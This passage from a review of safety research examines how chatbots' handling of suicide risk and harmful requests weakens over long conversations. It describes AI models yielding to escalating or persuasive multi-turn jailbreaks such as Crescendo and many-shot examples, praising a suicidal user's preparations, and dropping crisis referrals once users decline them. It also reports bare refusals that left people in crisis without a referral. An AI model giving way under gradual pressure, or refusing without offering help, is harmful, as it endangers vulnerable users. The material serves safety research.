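| Simulated user | messages that depend on its own replies | every reply | the average chance of failure over the conversation |

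Even the test with a simulated user reveals weakening only if the developer publishes the scores by position.

### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results on long conversations on 27 October, two months after the company acknowledged the problem. It described an update to GPT-5 made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. In the main test on suicide and self-harm, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated judge rated the updated model 91 percent compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, against 77 percent for the 15 August version. The failure rate thus fell from 23 to 9 percent, a drop of about 60 percent, which is close to the 65 percent reduction OpenAI estimated in real use.

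OpenAI tested long conversations separately. It wrote new test conversations based on real situations, chose those most likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The company did not state how many conversations it used, what counted as reliable, or how many messages each conversation had, so "longer" could mean 20 messages or 500. The post has a chart comparing model versions, and OpenAI says the October version's safety "holds up better", but outsiders cannot repeat the test without the test set.

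The model scored higher on long conversations (over 95 percent) than on the general set of hard conversations (91 percent), the reverse of what OpenAI had described in August. The most likely explanation is that the two tests differ in content and scoring, in which case comparing them doesn't show the effect of length. According to the chart's caption, the long conversations contained requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. The test therefore measured refusals, and a high refusal rate would not show whether the chatbot still offers a hotline after many messages.

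OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports smaller improvements for the same two versions. Between August and October, scores rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent on messages about intent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent on requests for instructions. These are gains of about six to nine points, compared with 14 in the post. The post's 91 percent could be an average of the two October scores, but its 77 percent is lower than both August scores, so it cannot be their average. The post must have used different conversations or a stricter standard, and OpenAI does not explain which.

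Clinicians also judged 630 replies about suicide and self-harm, and found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Across the topics OpenAI tested, they agreed with each other in only 71 to 77 percent of cases. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two people who each labelled a random half of the replies undesirable would agree half the time. The disagreement matters for the 91 percent because an automated judge has to apply someone's standard for a good reply, and a change of a few points may depend on whose standard it is. OpenAI did not publish the agreement for long conversations separately.

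The post also gave an idea of how many people such failures could affect. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also reports that 0.15 percent of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07 percent show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said that these groups overlap and that its detection methods wrongly flag some conversations because they have to be broad enough to catch rare cases.

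The 9 percent failure rate comes from test conversations that OpenAI picked because they were hard. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent average use, so the 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million users. But if even one in a thousand of these users received an unsafe reply, that would be 1,200 people a week. A test with 1,000 typical conversations and no failures could not rule this out, since that result is compatible with a failure rate three times as high.

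### Multi-turn scores in later system cards

OpenAI's next card, for GPT-5.1, showed how much the scores depend on the test. It described the offline test conversations as typically very long and as containing bad replies from earlier models. A score therefore partly measures how well a model recovers from those replies, as Anthropic's recovery test does. The card also lists scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. On requests for instructions, both versions scored about five points higher than in the addendum, so the improvement between them was the same. On messages about intent, however, both now scored 89.3 percent, and the six-point improvement in the addendum was gone. The most plausible reason is that OpenAI had changed the test conversations or the judge. It had cautioned in October that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. A chart of scores from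 successive cards may therefore show changes in the test rather than in ChatGPT's safety.

In March 2026 OpenAI added simulated users to its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the standard tests score the final reply in a fixed dialogue, while in the new ones the conversation changes with the model's replies, and a judge scores every reply. The simulated users are realistic but try to make the model fail. The tests covered self-harm, emotional reliance and other mental health topics, and OpenAI also ran them on two older models.

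| Model | Self-harm, fixed dialogue, last reply | Self-harm, simulated user, all replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 89.5% | 91.1% |

The scores in the two columns are close, and the newest model does worse than its predecessor in both. OpenAI reported the decline but said it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm replies when it tried the model with real users. It planned to investigate the discrepancy. The fixed dialogues also contain earlier messages, so neither column is a single-turn score, and the small differences between them do not show that length is harmless.

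The score from simulated users is the share of all the chatbot's replies that comply with the policy. This average can hide weakening, because a model that fails 8.9 percent of the time throughout would get the same 91.1 percent score as one whose failure rate rises evenly from zero at the first reply to 17.8 percent at the last.

The average also doesn't show how many users would get an unsafe reply. Suppose the test had 100 conversations with ten replies each. A score of 91.1 percent would then mean 89 unsafe replies, which could fall in as few as nine conversations or as many as 89. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of conversations with a failure or the score at each point in the conversation, although it must have both, since the judge scores every reply.

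OpenAI has continued to test with simulated users. It used them again for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, has a section on them under health. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI claims improvements in severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". The claim concerns the type of danger that a list of single prompts leaves out, but it rests on the company's own tests.

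Anthropic's system cards report single-turn and multi-turn results separately. In the multi-turn test on suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic had updated the judges to check, among other things, whether the model refers the user to crisis help, so the test covers more than forbidden content. The 94 percent is not comparable with OpenAI's 91.1 percent because the companies use different conversations and standards, and OpenAI measures only whether a response avoids a violation.

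Newer models have not improved steadily on these tests. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company said it had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its website, and that it was working on the training for later models. Other businesses that build products on the same models write their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get the correction. A month later, Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. But Anthropic noted that Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable when users asked how to reduce the harm of something risky, a change that a pass-or-fail score could miss.

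The results for Claude Mythos 5.1 are the clearest sign that single-prompt and multi-turn tests measure different things. In September 2026, Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, yet did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. GPT-4o had earlier shown the opposite pattern, with a perfect score on single prompts and a much lower score in dialogues.

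## Experiments on recognising and answering suicide risk as a conversation grows

Developers' multi-turn scores don't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. An experimenter can do this by keeping one message fixed and changing only the text before it. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) did so with statements about suicide in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, a preprint posted in July 2026 before peer review. They preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

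### One statement at many depths

Kalinich and colleagues inserted 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and some not, into eight transcripts, five from psychotherapy and three synthetic. They placed the statements at depths from 0 speaker turns, with no preceding conversation, to 200, after roughly a hundred exchanges. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether statements expressed suicidal ideation. The models made about 1.4 million such judgments.

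This design holds constant much of what changes in a real chat. The models judged conversations they had taken no part in, so they had no earlier concessions of their own to stay consistent with, and in the therapy transcripts nobody was pressing them for a harmful answer. Length, content and the choice of model still vary. The models only had to classify the conversations, so the results apply fairly directly to filters that scan chats for signs of risk. They apply less directly to chatbots, which also have to write a good reply to a distressed user.

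### What an F1 score measures

Kalinich and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of the real risk statements that the model finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so excellent precision can't make up for poor recall. The table shows invented results for a test with 100 risk statements and 100 harmless ones.

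| Risk statements found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 53 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Of the two models with an F1 of 0.69, one misses 40 people at risk, while the other misses 20 but raises more than three times as many false alarms. Missed cases are usually worse for a crisis service, but F1 counts both errors equally. Flagging every statement without reading it still scores 0.67 (last row), so a fall from 0.80 to 0.69 removes most of a model's advantage over flagging everything.

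### Detection fell in every model family

F1 scores fell with depth in every model family. Larger and newer models scored higher than smaller and older ones, but theirs also fell. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both depth 0 and depth 200.

Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models (those that companies sell access to without releasing the model itself) scored above the clinicians' average at 200 turns. A model can get worse over a conversation and still outperform clinicians. If its score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, for instance, its distance from a perfect score has doubled, but it still does better than a clinician at 0.86. Someone choosing between a model and a human reader for this task would compare their scores, but someone who has tested a model only on isolated statements needs to know how much its score falls as a chat gets longer.

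The clinicians' stability is not very surprising, because a person judging one statement can ignore the hundred pages before it. A language model processes the whole context each time, and the earlier text affects the result whether or not it is relevant.

To find out whether length or content caused the changes in F1, Kalinich and colleagues tested twelve of the best models in different kinds of conversation, up to 1,500 turns long. Length alone did not explain the changes. The content and direction of the preceding conversation mattered, and F1 fell most in an adversarial context, one built to push the model off its task. A safeguard that still works after 200 turns of recipe planning could therefore fail after 200 turns of a different kind of conversation. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, harmless filler lowered performance more than unsafe text did. This was because the guardrail models had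 to find unsafe passages anywhere in the text, and unsafe filler gave them more to find. In the suicide study the target was always one statement, so additional text could only distract from it or mislead the model.

### What restating the instructions recovers

The twelve models also did the task with the instructions restated. On therapy transcripts, this raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered a median of 89 percent of what the models had lost. On the adversarial transcripts, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38 percent of the loss.

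On therapy transcripts, the reminder's gain of 0.12 made up 89 percent of the loss, so the loss was about 0.13. On adversarial transcripts, the gain of 0.08 made up 38 percent, so the loss was about 0.21. After the reminder, the models were about 0.01 below their starting score on therapy transcripts and about 0.13 below it on adversarial ones. These estimates are rough because they come from dividing one median by another.

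Repeating the instructions restored nearly all of the lost performance on therapy transcripts, so the original instructions had probably lost influence as text piled up after them. If the models had become worse at understanding the statement itself, the reminder should not have helped much. But a reminder could also help by directing the model to the statement it has to judge, so the cause is not completely settled.

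An instruction can lose influence as a conversation grows because of how these models weigh text. To produce each word, a model takes a weighted combination of information from all the text in its context. This step is called attention, and the weights in each such step add up to one. If every token had the same weight, an instruction of 100 tokens would have 9 percent of the total when 1,000 tokens of conversation follow it, and 0.5 percent when 20,000 follow it. Real weights are far from equal. *Is Length Really A Liability?* reviews earlier research which found that models give unusually high weight to the very first tokens and make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. An instruction at the very beginning may therefore keep more influence than the simple calculation suggests, and one that arrives at message 30 of 200 may keep less.

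A model can remember an instruction and still follow it less as a conversation grows. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tracked "retention", roughly whether a model still holds to what a dialogue established earlier, on 40 scenarios. Between turn 20 and turn 50, retention fell from 92.5 to 82.5 percent for GPT-5.4, from 47.5 to 32.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100 to 95 percent for a DeepSeek model. Most failures at turns 30 to 50 were of a kind the paper links to a growing gap between recall and compliance, in which a model can still state what it should do but does something else. The sample is small, so a ten-point drop is only four scenarios. The differences between models are much larger than the effect of 30 more turns on any one of them.

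Laban and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation for why models get lost in multi-turn conversation. As *Is Length Really A Liability?* summarises it, a model that receives an incomplete request makes a wrong assumption early on, and the assumption persists. Unlike fading, this process depends on the model's own earlier replies. The transcripts in the suicide study contained no such replies, so it can't explain the decline there. Both processes could occur at once in a real chat, and they would need different remedies, because repeating an instruction makes up for its distance but leaves the model's earlier mistakes in the context.

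The 62 percent of the loss that remained on adversarial transcripts needs a further explanation. Kalinich and colleagues label that condition "MSJ", probably short for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the context with examples of compliance. These examples teach the model a pattern that competes with the instruction, even when the instruction is recent.

OpenAI attributed the weakening to its safety training, but the suicide study gives more direct evidence about instructions in the context, such as system prompts. If these instructions lose influence as a conversation grows, as the results suggest, a correction in the system prompt, like the one Anthropic made in June 2026, would work better in early replies than in late ones unless the developer repeats it, as some products do with reminders.

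### Recognising risk and answering it are different tasks

A model that detects suicidal ideation may still respond badly. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested how much recognition helps by giving it to the model for free. They collected over 3,200 social media posts about suicide or self-harm and had eight models reply to each post under four conditions:

- the post alone;
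- the post with labels stating what kind of suicidal or self-harm content it contained;
- the post with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write;
- the post with both.

The protocol explained how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and connect them to support, with different guidance for three levels of concern. An automated judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed or agreeing with a harmful belief. When models were given only the post, between 18 and 64 percent of their replies to posts from a Reddit forum on suicide had at least one fault, depending on the model. The most common fault was not paying attention to the disclosure. Most refusals came from a few models. Phi-4-mini refused most often, declining to engage with 21 to 28 percent of posts.

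The labels made the models engage more, but did not reliably reduce the faults and sometimes increased them. The protocol consistently reduced both faults and refusals. The models needed instructions on how to use the information about the user, as well as the information itself. A model that kept a perfect F1 for detection over 1,500 turns might therefore still give poor replies throughout. The protocol is also an instruction, so it might lose influence in a long chat. Goel and colleagues used single messages, so they could not see whether it does.

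Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested replies within short conversations. They wrote eight sequences of five user messages in which suicide risk rose from vague distress to an emergency, plus four sequences of severe distress without suicidal intent as controls. Between 20 July and 5 August 2026 they entered the sequences into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Three experts had decided in advance by which message a reply had to direct the user to real-world help, and how urgently. Two trained raters judged the replies without knowing which app had written them.

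| What the chatbot received | Sequences with timely, appropriate help |
|---|---|
| Only the latest message, in a new chat | 10 of 24 (41.7%) |
| All the user's messages so far in one prompt, with an instruction to consider them all | 21 of 24 (87.5%) |
| The five messages in an ordinary conversation | 12 of 24 (50.0%) |

In an ordinary conversation, the chatbots had all of the user's disclosures in their context but did only slightly better than when they saw one message at a time. They did much better when they received the same disclosures together, along with an explicit instruction. This resembles the gain from restating instructions in the detection study, and it appeared after five messages, far too few to make a context long. The chatbots had trouble combining scattered hints, which can happen in any conversation where a person discloses gradually.

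Liu and colleagues caution that the two formats differ in several ways. The single prompt removes the chatbot's own replies, puts the disclosures side by side and adds the instruction, and any of these changes could have produced the gain. A fourth condition, with the same list but no instruction, would have shown how much the instruction contributed. The gap between the single prompt and the ordinary chat was largest for Doubao, smaller and uncertain for Gemini, and absent for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between products is exploratory because it used only eight risk sequences, but it again suggests that the model matters at least as much as the format.

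### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to talk

In the study of OLMo-2-32b introduced at the start, the model invited the fictional clients to continue less and less often as they disclosed more. Judd and colleagues call this change withdrawal, and no test of detection would pick it up.

They estimated the effect with a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, that accounted for the number of earlier messages, the risk factor disclosed in the latest message, and differences between therapists. The type of disclosure seemed to matter even in the first message. The estimated chance of an invitation was about 20 percent if that message was about hopelessness and 5 percent if it was about past self-injury without suicidal intent, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. When the disclosure of self-injury came seventh, the chance was 0.8 percent, with a range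 from 0.1 to 3.5 percent.

By contrast, the model became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on. In the first exchange, it explicitly acknowledged the danger about 85 percent of the time when the client mentioned self-injury, but only 27 percent of the time when the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The odds of acknowledgement then rose by 62 percent with roughly every two exchanges, which takes the rate for past suicidal thoughts to about 61 percent at the seventh exchange.

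A chatbot's withdrawal matters because clinicians have good reason to keep conversations about suicide open. Judd and colleagues cite reviews that found that asking about suicide in a clinical setting does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that treatments addressing suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. A person who chose a chatbot because it seemed free of stigma may take its sudden withdrawal as a rejection. But the therapists rated replies against clinical guidelines and did not measure how real users felt or what they did next. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* also acknowledges that therapists are not the people most likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

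The therapists followed a fixed sequence of statements, which they put in their own words, so the model's replies didn't affect what the clients disclosed. Judd and colleagues also randomised the order of risk factors, so the decline is unlikely to come from one especially difficult topic always arriving last. They did not include clients who sent six ordinary messages before a single disclosure, a comparison that would have separated the effect of conversation length from that of disclosure.

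Goel and colleagues found a possible mechanism in other open models. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests, and found signs that the same difference is involved when models refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The models may be treating these disclosures like harmful requests. If each new disclosure adds to that activity, withdrawal would grow with the number of disclosures in a conversation rather than with its length. This is only a hypothesis, because they did not test OLMo or conversations with earlier messages. Removing the refusal-related activity made two models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer.

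OLMo-2-32b is a single model from 2025, about as capable as GPT-4o mini, and it runs without the extra safeguards of a commercial product, so the rates do not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. A developer could look for this pattern in its own tests by counting invitations at each position.

### Harmful replies early in a crisis

The largest simulation of psychological crises found many bad replies near the beginning of conversations, whereas in OpenAI's account of weakening safeguards the good reply comes first and the bad one much later. For that simulation, described in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to serious harm, involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They varied the user's age, gender, income and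 circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios.

For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote a series of user messages that followed a clinical model of how the condition develops, with three stages for suicide, five for homicide and four for the others. The series opened with one or two harmless messages, and each stage then had three to five. Four models replied to the messages with the whole conversation in their context. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither. It rated 37 percent as making the situation worse, and 54.8 percent of those came in the first two stages.

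The first two stages also make up about half of the material, which makes that figure less striking. The six conditions have 24 stages in total, and 12 of those are a first or second stage. If harmful replies had been equally common at every stage, about 50 percent would have fallen in the first two. The rates at each stage are more informative than that share.

| Stage of the crisis | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick | Euryale 70B |
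|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 35.2% | 30.8% | 60.9% |
| 4 (no suicide scenarios) | 6.9% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 60.5% |
| 5 (homicide only) | 7.9% | 47.7% | 34.4% | 86.5% |

For three of the models, the rate of harmful replies fell steadily from the first stage to the fourth, by two thirds in GPT-5's case. Euryale, a version of Llama that hobbyists adapted for role-play, started with a high rate that rose slightly. All four models did worse at the fifth stage than at the fourth, though GPT-5 only by a point. Since the fifth stage exists only for homicide, one of the subjects the models handled worst, the increase reflects the topic as well as the severity.

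Archiwaranguprok and colleagues attribute the early failures to people expressing distress indirectly at first. Safety training seems to take effect later, when the user states the distress outright. One of their examples, from the last stage of a suicide scenario, supports this explanation. The user describes putting bills on automatic payment and leaving documents in a folder for a niece, and Gemma praises this as practical and brave. The model missed the danger even this late in the conversation because the message was indirect. By the same reasoning, a message that names suicide openly may get a safe reply at any point.

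The judging method may exaggerate the early failures. GPT-5-mini rated each message and reply without the earlier conversation, but it was given a description of the whole scenario, including the expected ending. It therefore had information the chatbot lacked, such as that a child's cheerful chat about a puppy would lead to dependence on the chatbot. This could make it rate a friendly reply that seemed harmless at the time as a missed warning. Clinicians did not check the ratings.

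The conversations also averaged only about 19 user messages. "Late" in this study means around the fifteenth reply, which a heavy user such as Adam Raine could reach within minutes. A model could improve over 19 messages as the danger becomes clear, then deteriorate over the next 200. The results give reason not to assume that the first replies are the safest, but they don't contradict evidence from much longer chats.

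The type of harm changed along with the rate. In the early stages, the models more often made light of the problem or went along with it, for example by congratulating someone on skipping a meal. One group of 810 harmful replies, almost all from Llama, consisted mainly of bare refusals such as "I can't help with that". Of this group, 41 percent came at the fourth stage, when the user was in the worst condition. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues counted the refusals as making things worse because they left a person in crisis without a referral or explanation.

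## When the user repeats or gradually escalates a harmful request

The fictional clients in the suicide experiments disclosed more and more, but none of them was trying to get an answer the chatbot had refused. Other users repeat a harmful request, reword it or approach it in small steps, and a chatbot that refused at first sometimes gives in. A jailbreak is a way of writing to a model that gets it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Chatbots can also give in to pressure that isn't hostile. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), eight of 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help in at least half of their conversations after a simulated suicidal user had declined it once.

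### One goal pursued for a hundred messages

Multi-turn safety tests commonly run for three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis ran conversations to depth 101, which is the chatbot's 51st reply. Their shorter conversations end at depth 11, the sixth reply.

The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each model was tested on two harmful goals, one about medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable, and it was instructed to keep pursuing the goal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

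In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, which produced a tree of 2,048 paths by depth 11. Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and goal. Because the number of paths doubles with every message, full trees are impossible at greater depth, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths per model and goal.

| Model and goal | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
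|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe-response rate fell from 96 percent at the first reply to 49 percent at the sixth, then to about 30 percent over the next 45 replies. The first-reply figures are the least certain. In the short conversations, each is based on 20 replies (two in each of ten trees), so even if all 20 were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

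The simulated user's messages grew milder over the long conversations. From a depth of about 30 to 40, the classifier labelled around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the share of the chatbot's replies labelled safe kept falling. If the chatbot had reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer again.

But the classifier may have missed indirect requests, such as "Continue" sent after a reply that gave half of a dangerous answer. It may also rate a late reply more harshly because the conversation around it is hostile. Salmani and Lewis therefore attribute the decline to sustained persistence in general, not to the number of turns or the history alone. They had no comparison group in which a user talked for a hundred messages without pressing for anything. The study covers two requests and one judge, and Salmani and Lewis call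 it a proof of concept.

### Asking for slightly more each time

The simulated users in that experiment persisted, but they weren't designed to be clever about it. Crescendo, a technique introduced by Mark Russinovich and colleagues in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), is more deliberate. The user begins with a harmless question on a related topic, and each later message asks for slightly more than the last reply gave. No single message looks alarming, so safeguards that mainly react to the user's messages have little to detect. The paper compares the technique to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

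People were good at this before automated tools were. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers hired expert red teamers to attack models through an ordinary chat window. The testers produced 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages, or about five each. They succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks did against the same four defences. In a separate test, they recovered some of the dangerous biological knowledge that developers had tried to make a model forget. However, the human attacks both had more turns and were written by experts, so the comparison with automated attacks doesn't separate the two effects.

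*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared sending the same content in one message with spreading it over several turns. The outcomes differed, but neither format was always more effective, and protection against attacks in one format did not guarantee protection against attacks in the other.

Early success rates are hard to compare because each research team chose its own judge and number of attempts. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five multi-turn methods under equal conditions on 159 harmful requests. Each method had at most ten exchanges with the model per request, and an attempt counted as successful only if three judges agreed. One method's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 87 to 18 percent when all three judges had to agree, and another's against GPT-5 fell from 81 to 46 percent when it had fewer exchanges.

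Crescendo performed best overall, succeeding on 67 percent of requests with GPT-4o and 18 percent with GPT-5. No method succeeded on more than 25 percent of requests with GPT-5. Both models received the same tests, so the gap comes from the models or from the filters that OpenAI runs around them. A tester using the commercial service cannot separate the effects of the two.

Results from October 2026 show the same spread among newer models. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran two automated methods for five turns on the same set of 159 requests.

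| Model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

The most resistant model in the table still produced a harmful reply to about one request in seven after only five messages under the stronger method. Another model did so almost six times as often, so the choices made by the resistant model's developer clearly made a difference.

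Ordinary argument can be enough to make a model fulfill a harmful request it first refused. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to write persuasive essays for positions such as Holocaust denial or the rejection of vaccines, and the models refused. A simulated user, played by a model of the same class, then argued with them, and they wrote the essays within a five-turn conversation. In some cases the simulated user was a second copy of the same model. Nogueira and colleagues had not told the simulated user which arguments to make.

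### Many examples in one message

A user can also imitate a long conversation inside a single message. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, the message contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. The model continues the pattern and answers the request. The technique became practical when developers extended context windows to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which also made chatbots more useful.

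Researchers measure this effect with the negative log-likelihood, −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply. It is zero when the reply is certain and large when the reply is unlikely. Anil and colleagues found that −log P falls as a power law, roughly C × n^(−α), where n is the number of examples and C and α depend on the model and the type of request. If α were 0.3, ten times as many examples would halve −log P, which would raise a harmful reply's probability from 1 percent to 10 percent. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B.

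Other tests have found less regular results. *PANDAS* (2025) tested models with about eight billion parameters and did not see success rise steadily with the number of examples. It attributes this to small models retaining less of the long texts they accept. Developers may also have trained a model against attacks with one particular number of examples. A few examples do little against some models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues placed 20 examples before each of 50 harmful requests. One judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, counted no successes with Llama 2, one with Qwen3-8B and 22 with Vicuna, which had complied with 12 of the requests without any examples. Another judge, a trained classifier, counted two with Vicuna and none with the other models.

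Many-shot jailbreaking needs only one reply and involves no escalation over time. When adding examples to the prompt makes a harmful reply more likely, the text in the context must be the cause, because the user has made only one attempt.

### Why a model gives way

Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier concessions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, offers some support. When a model's first reply broke one of the benchmark's requirements, a simulated user unaware of the requirements continued the conversation for three more exchanges. The model broke the same requirement again about 68 percent of the time in each exchange, so the failures persisted without getting worse. But a first failure also identifies a question that the model handles badly, and it might have kept failing on that question whatever it had said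 before.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In an experiment by Meincke and colleagues with 126,000 conversations, several persuasion techniques from psychology made models more willing to comply with objectionable requests. The strongest was commitment, in which the model first agrees to a smaller request. With GPT-5 mini, it raised the share of requests the model did not refuse from 33 to 66 percent. Refusals also seem to persist. Singhania and colleagues found that multi-turn attacks succeeded in only 6.6 percent of conversations that began with a refusal, compared with 54.7 percent of the others. Jordan notes that this estimate is observational, and a first refusal may be a sign that the request is one the model treats most strictly.

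Models may also give in because training on human approval has made them more likely to agree with users, but this cannot be the whole explanation. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reduced sycophancy by altering models' internal activity and found that they did not consistently refuse direct harmful requests more often. However, refusing a plain request is easier than refusing a user who adds praise or disappointment, and the paper treats refusal under that kind of pressure as a separate question.

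Many-shot jailbreaking most likely works because language models learn patterns from examples in their context, without further training. The same may happen in real conversations. After ten replies that each supplied a little of what the user wanted, the context contains ten examples of compliance, all written by the model. Learning from examples can also improve safety. Jordan reports that Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that inserting invented refusals into the context makes attacks succeed less often.

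Another explanation concerns the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from these representations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful from harmless text in single exchanges, and the probes were more than 99 percent accurate on new examples. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final, harmful reply the same, and varied only how many of the preceding exchanges the model saw.

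The probe usually classed more of the final reply as harmful when the context held only the last exchange than when it held more of the conversation. The share generally dropped sharply once one earlier exchange was added, and with the full conversation the reply looked closer to harmless text than to harmful text. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for why Crescendo works. In their account, no step contains an explicitly harmful request, so the model's processing never resembles the cases its safety training covered, and by the last step the context supplies everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer.

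A further test weakens the idea that earlier replies influence a model because the model wrote them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the probe's results hardly changed. The content of the earlier replies seemed to matter more than who had written them.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They tested three models of similar size with three multi-turn techniques and found that the internal signal of harmfulness became clearer as conversations went on. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The signal of harmfulness pointed in a largely different direction from the signal associated with whether the attack succeeded, so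 a model might detect that a conversation is harmful and still comply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's representation of its own reply, using probes trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message and found their clearest signal by training on multi-turn conversations. A probe trained only on single exchanges may miss a signal that a better one would find. Husieva and Alvarez also point out that the earlier study rests on five handmade attacks against one model. Their own results are limited too, because later messages in an attack may state the harmful aim more openly and so be easier to recognise. Neither study shows that changing the representation would change the reply.

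### Are many messages only many tries?

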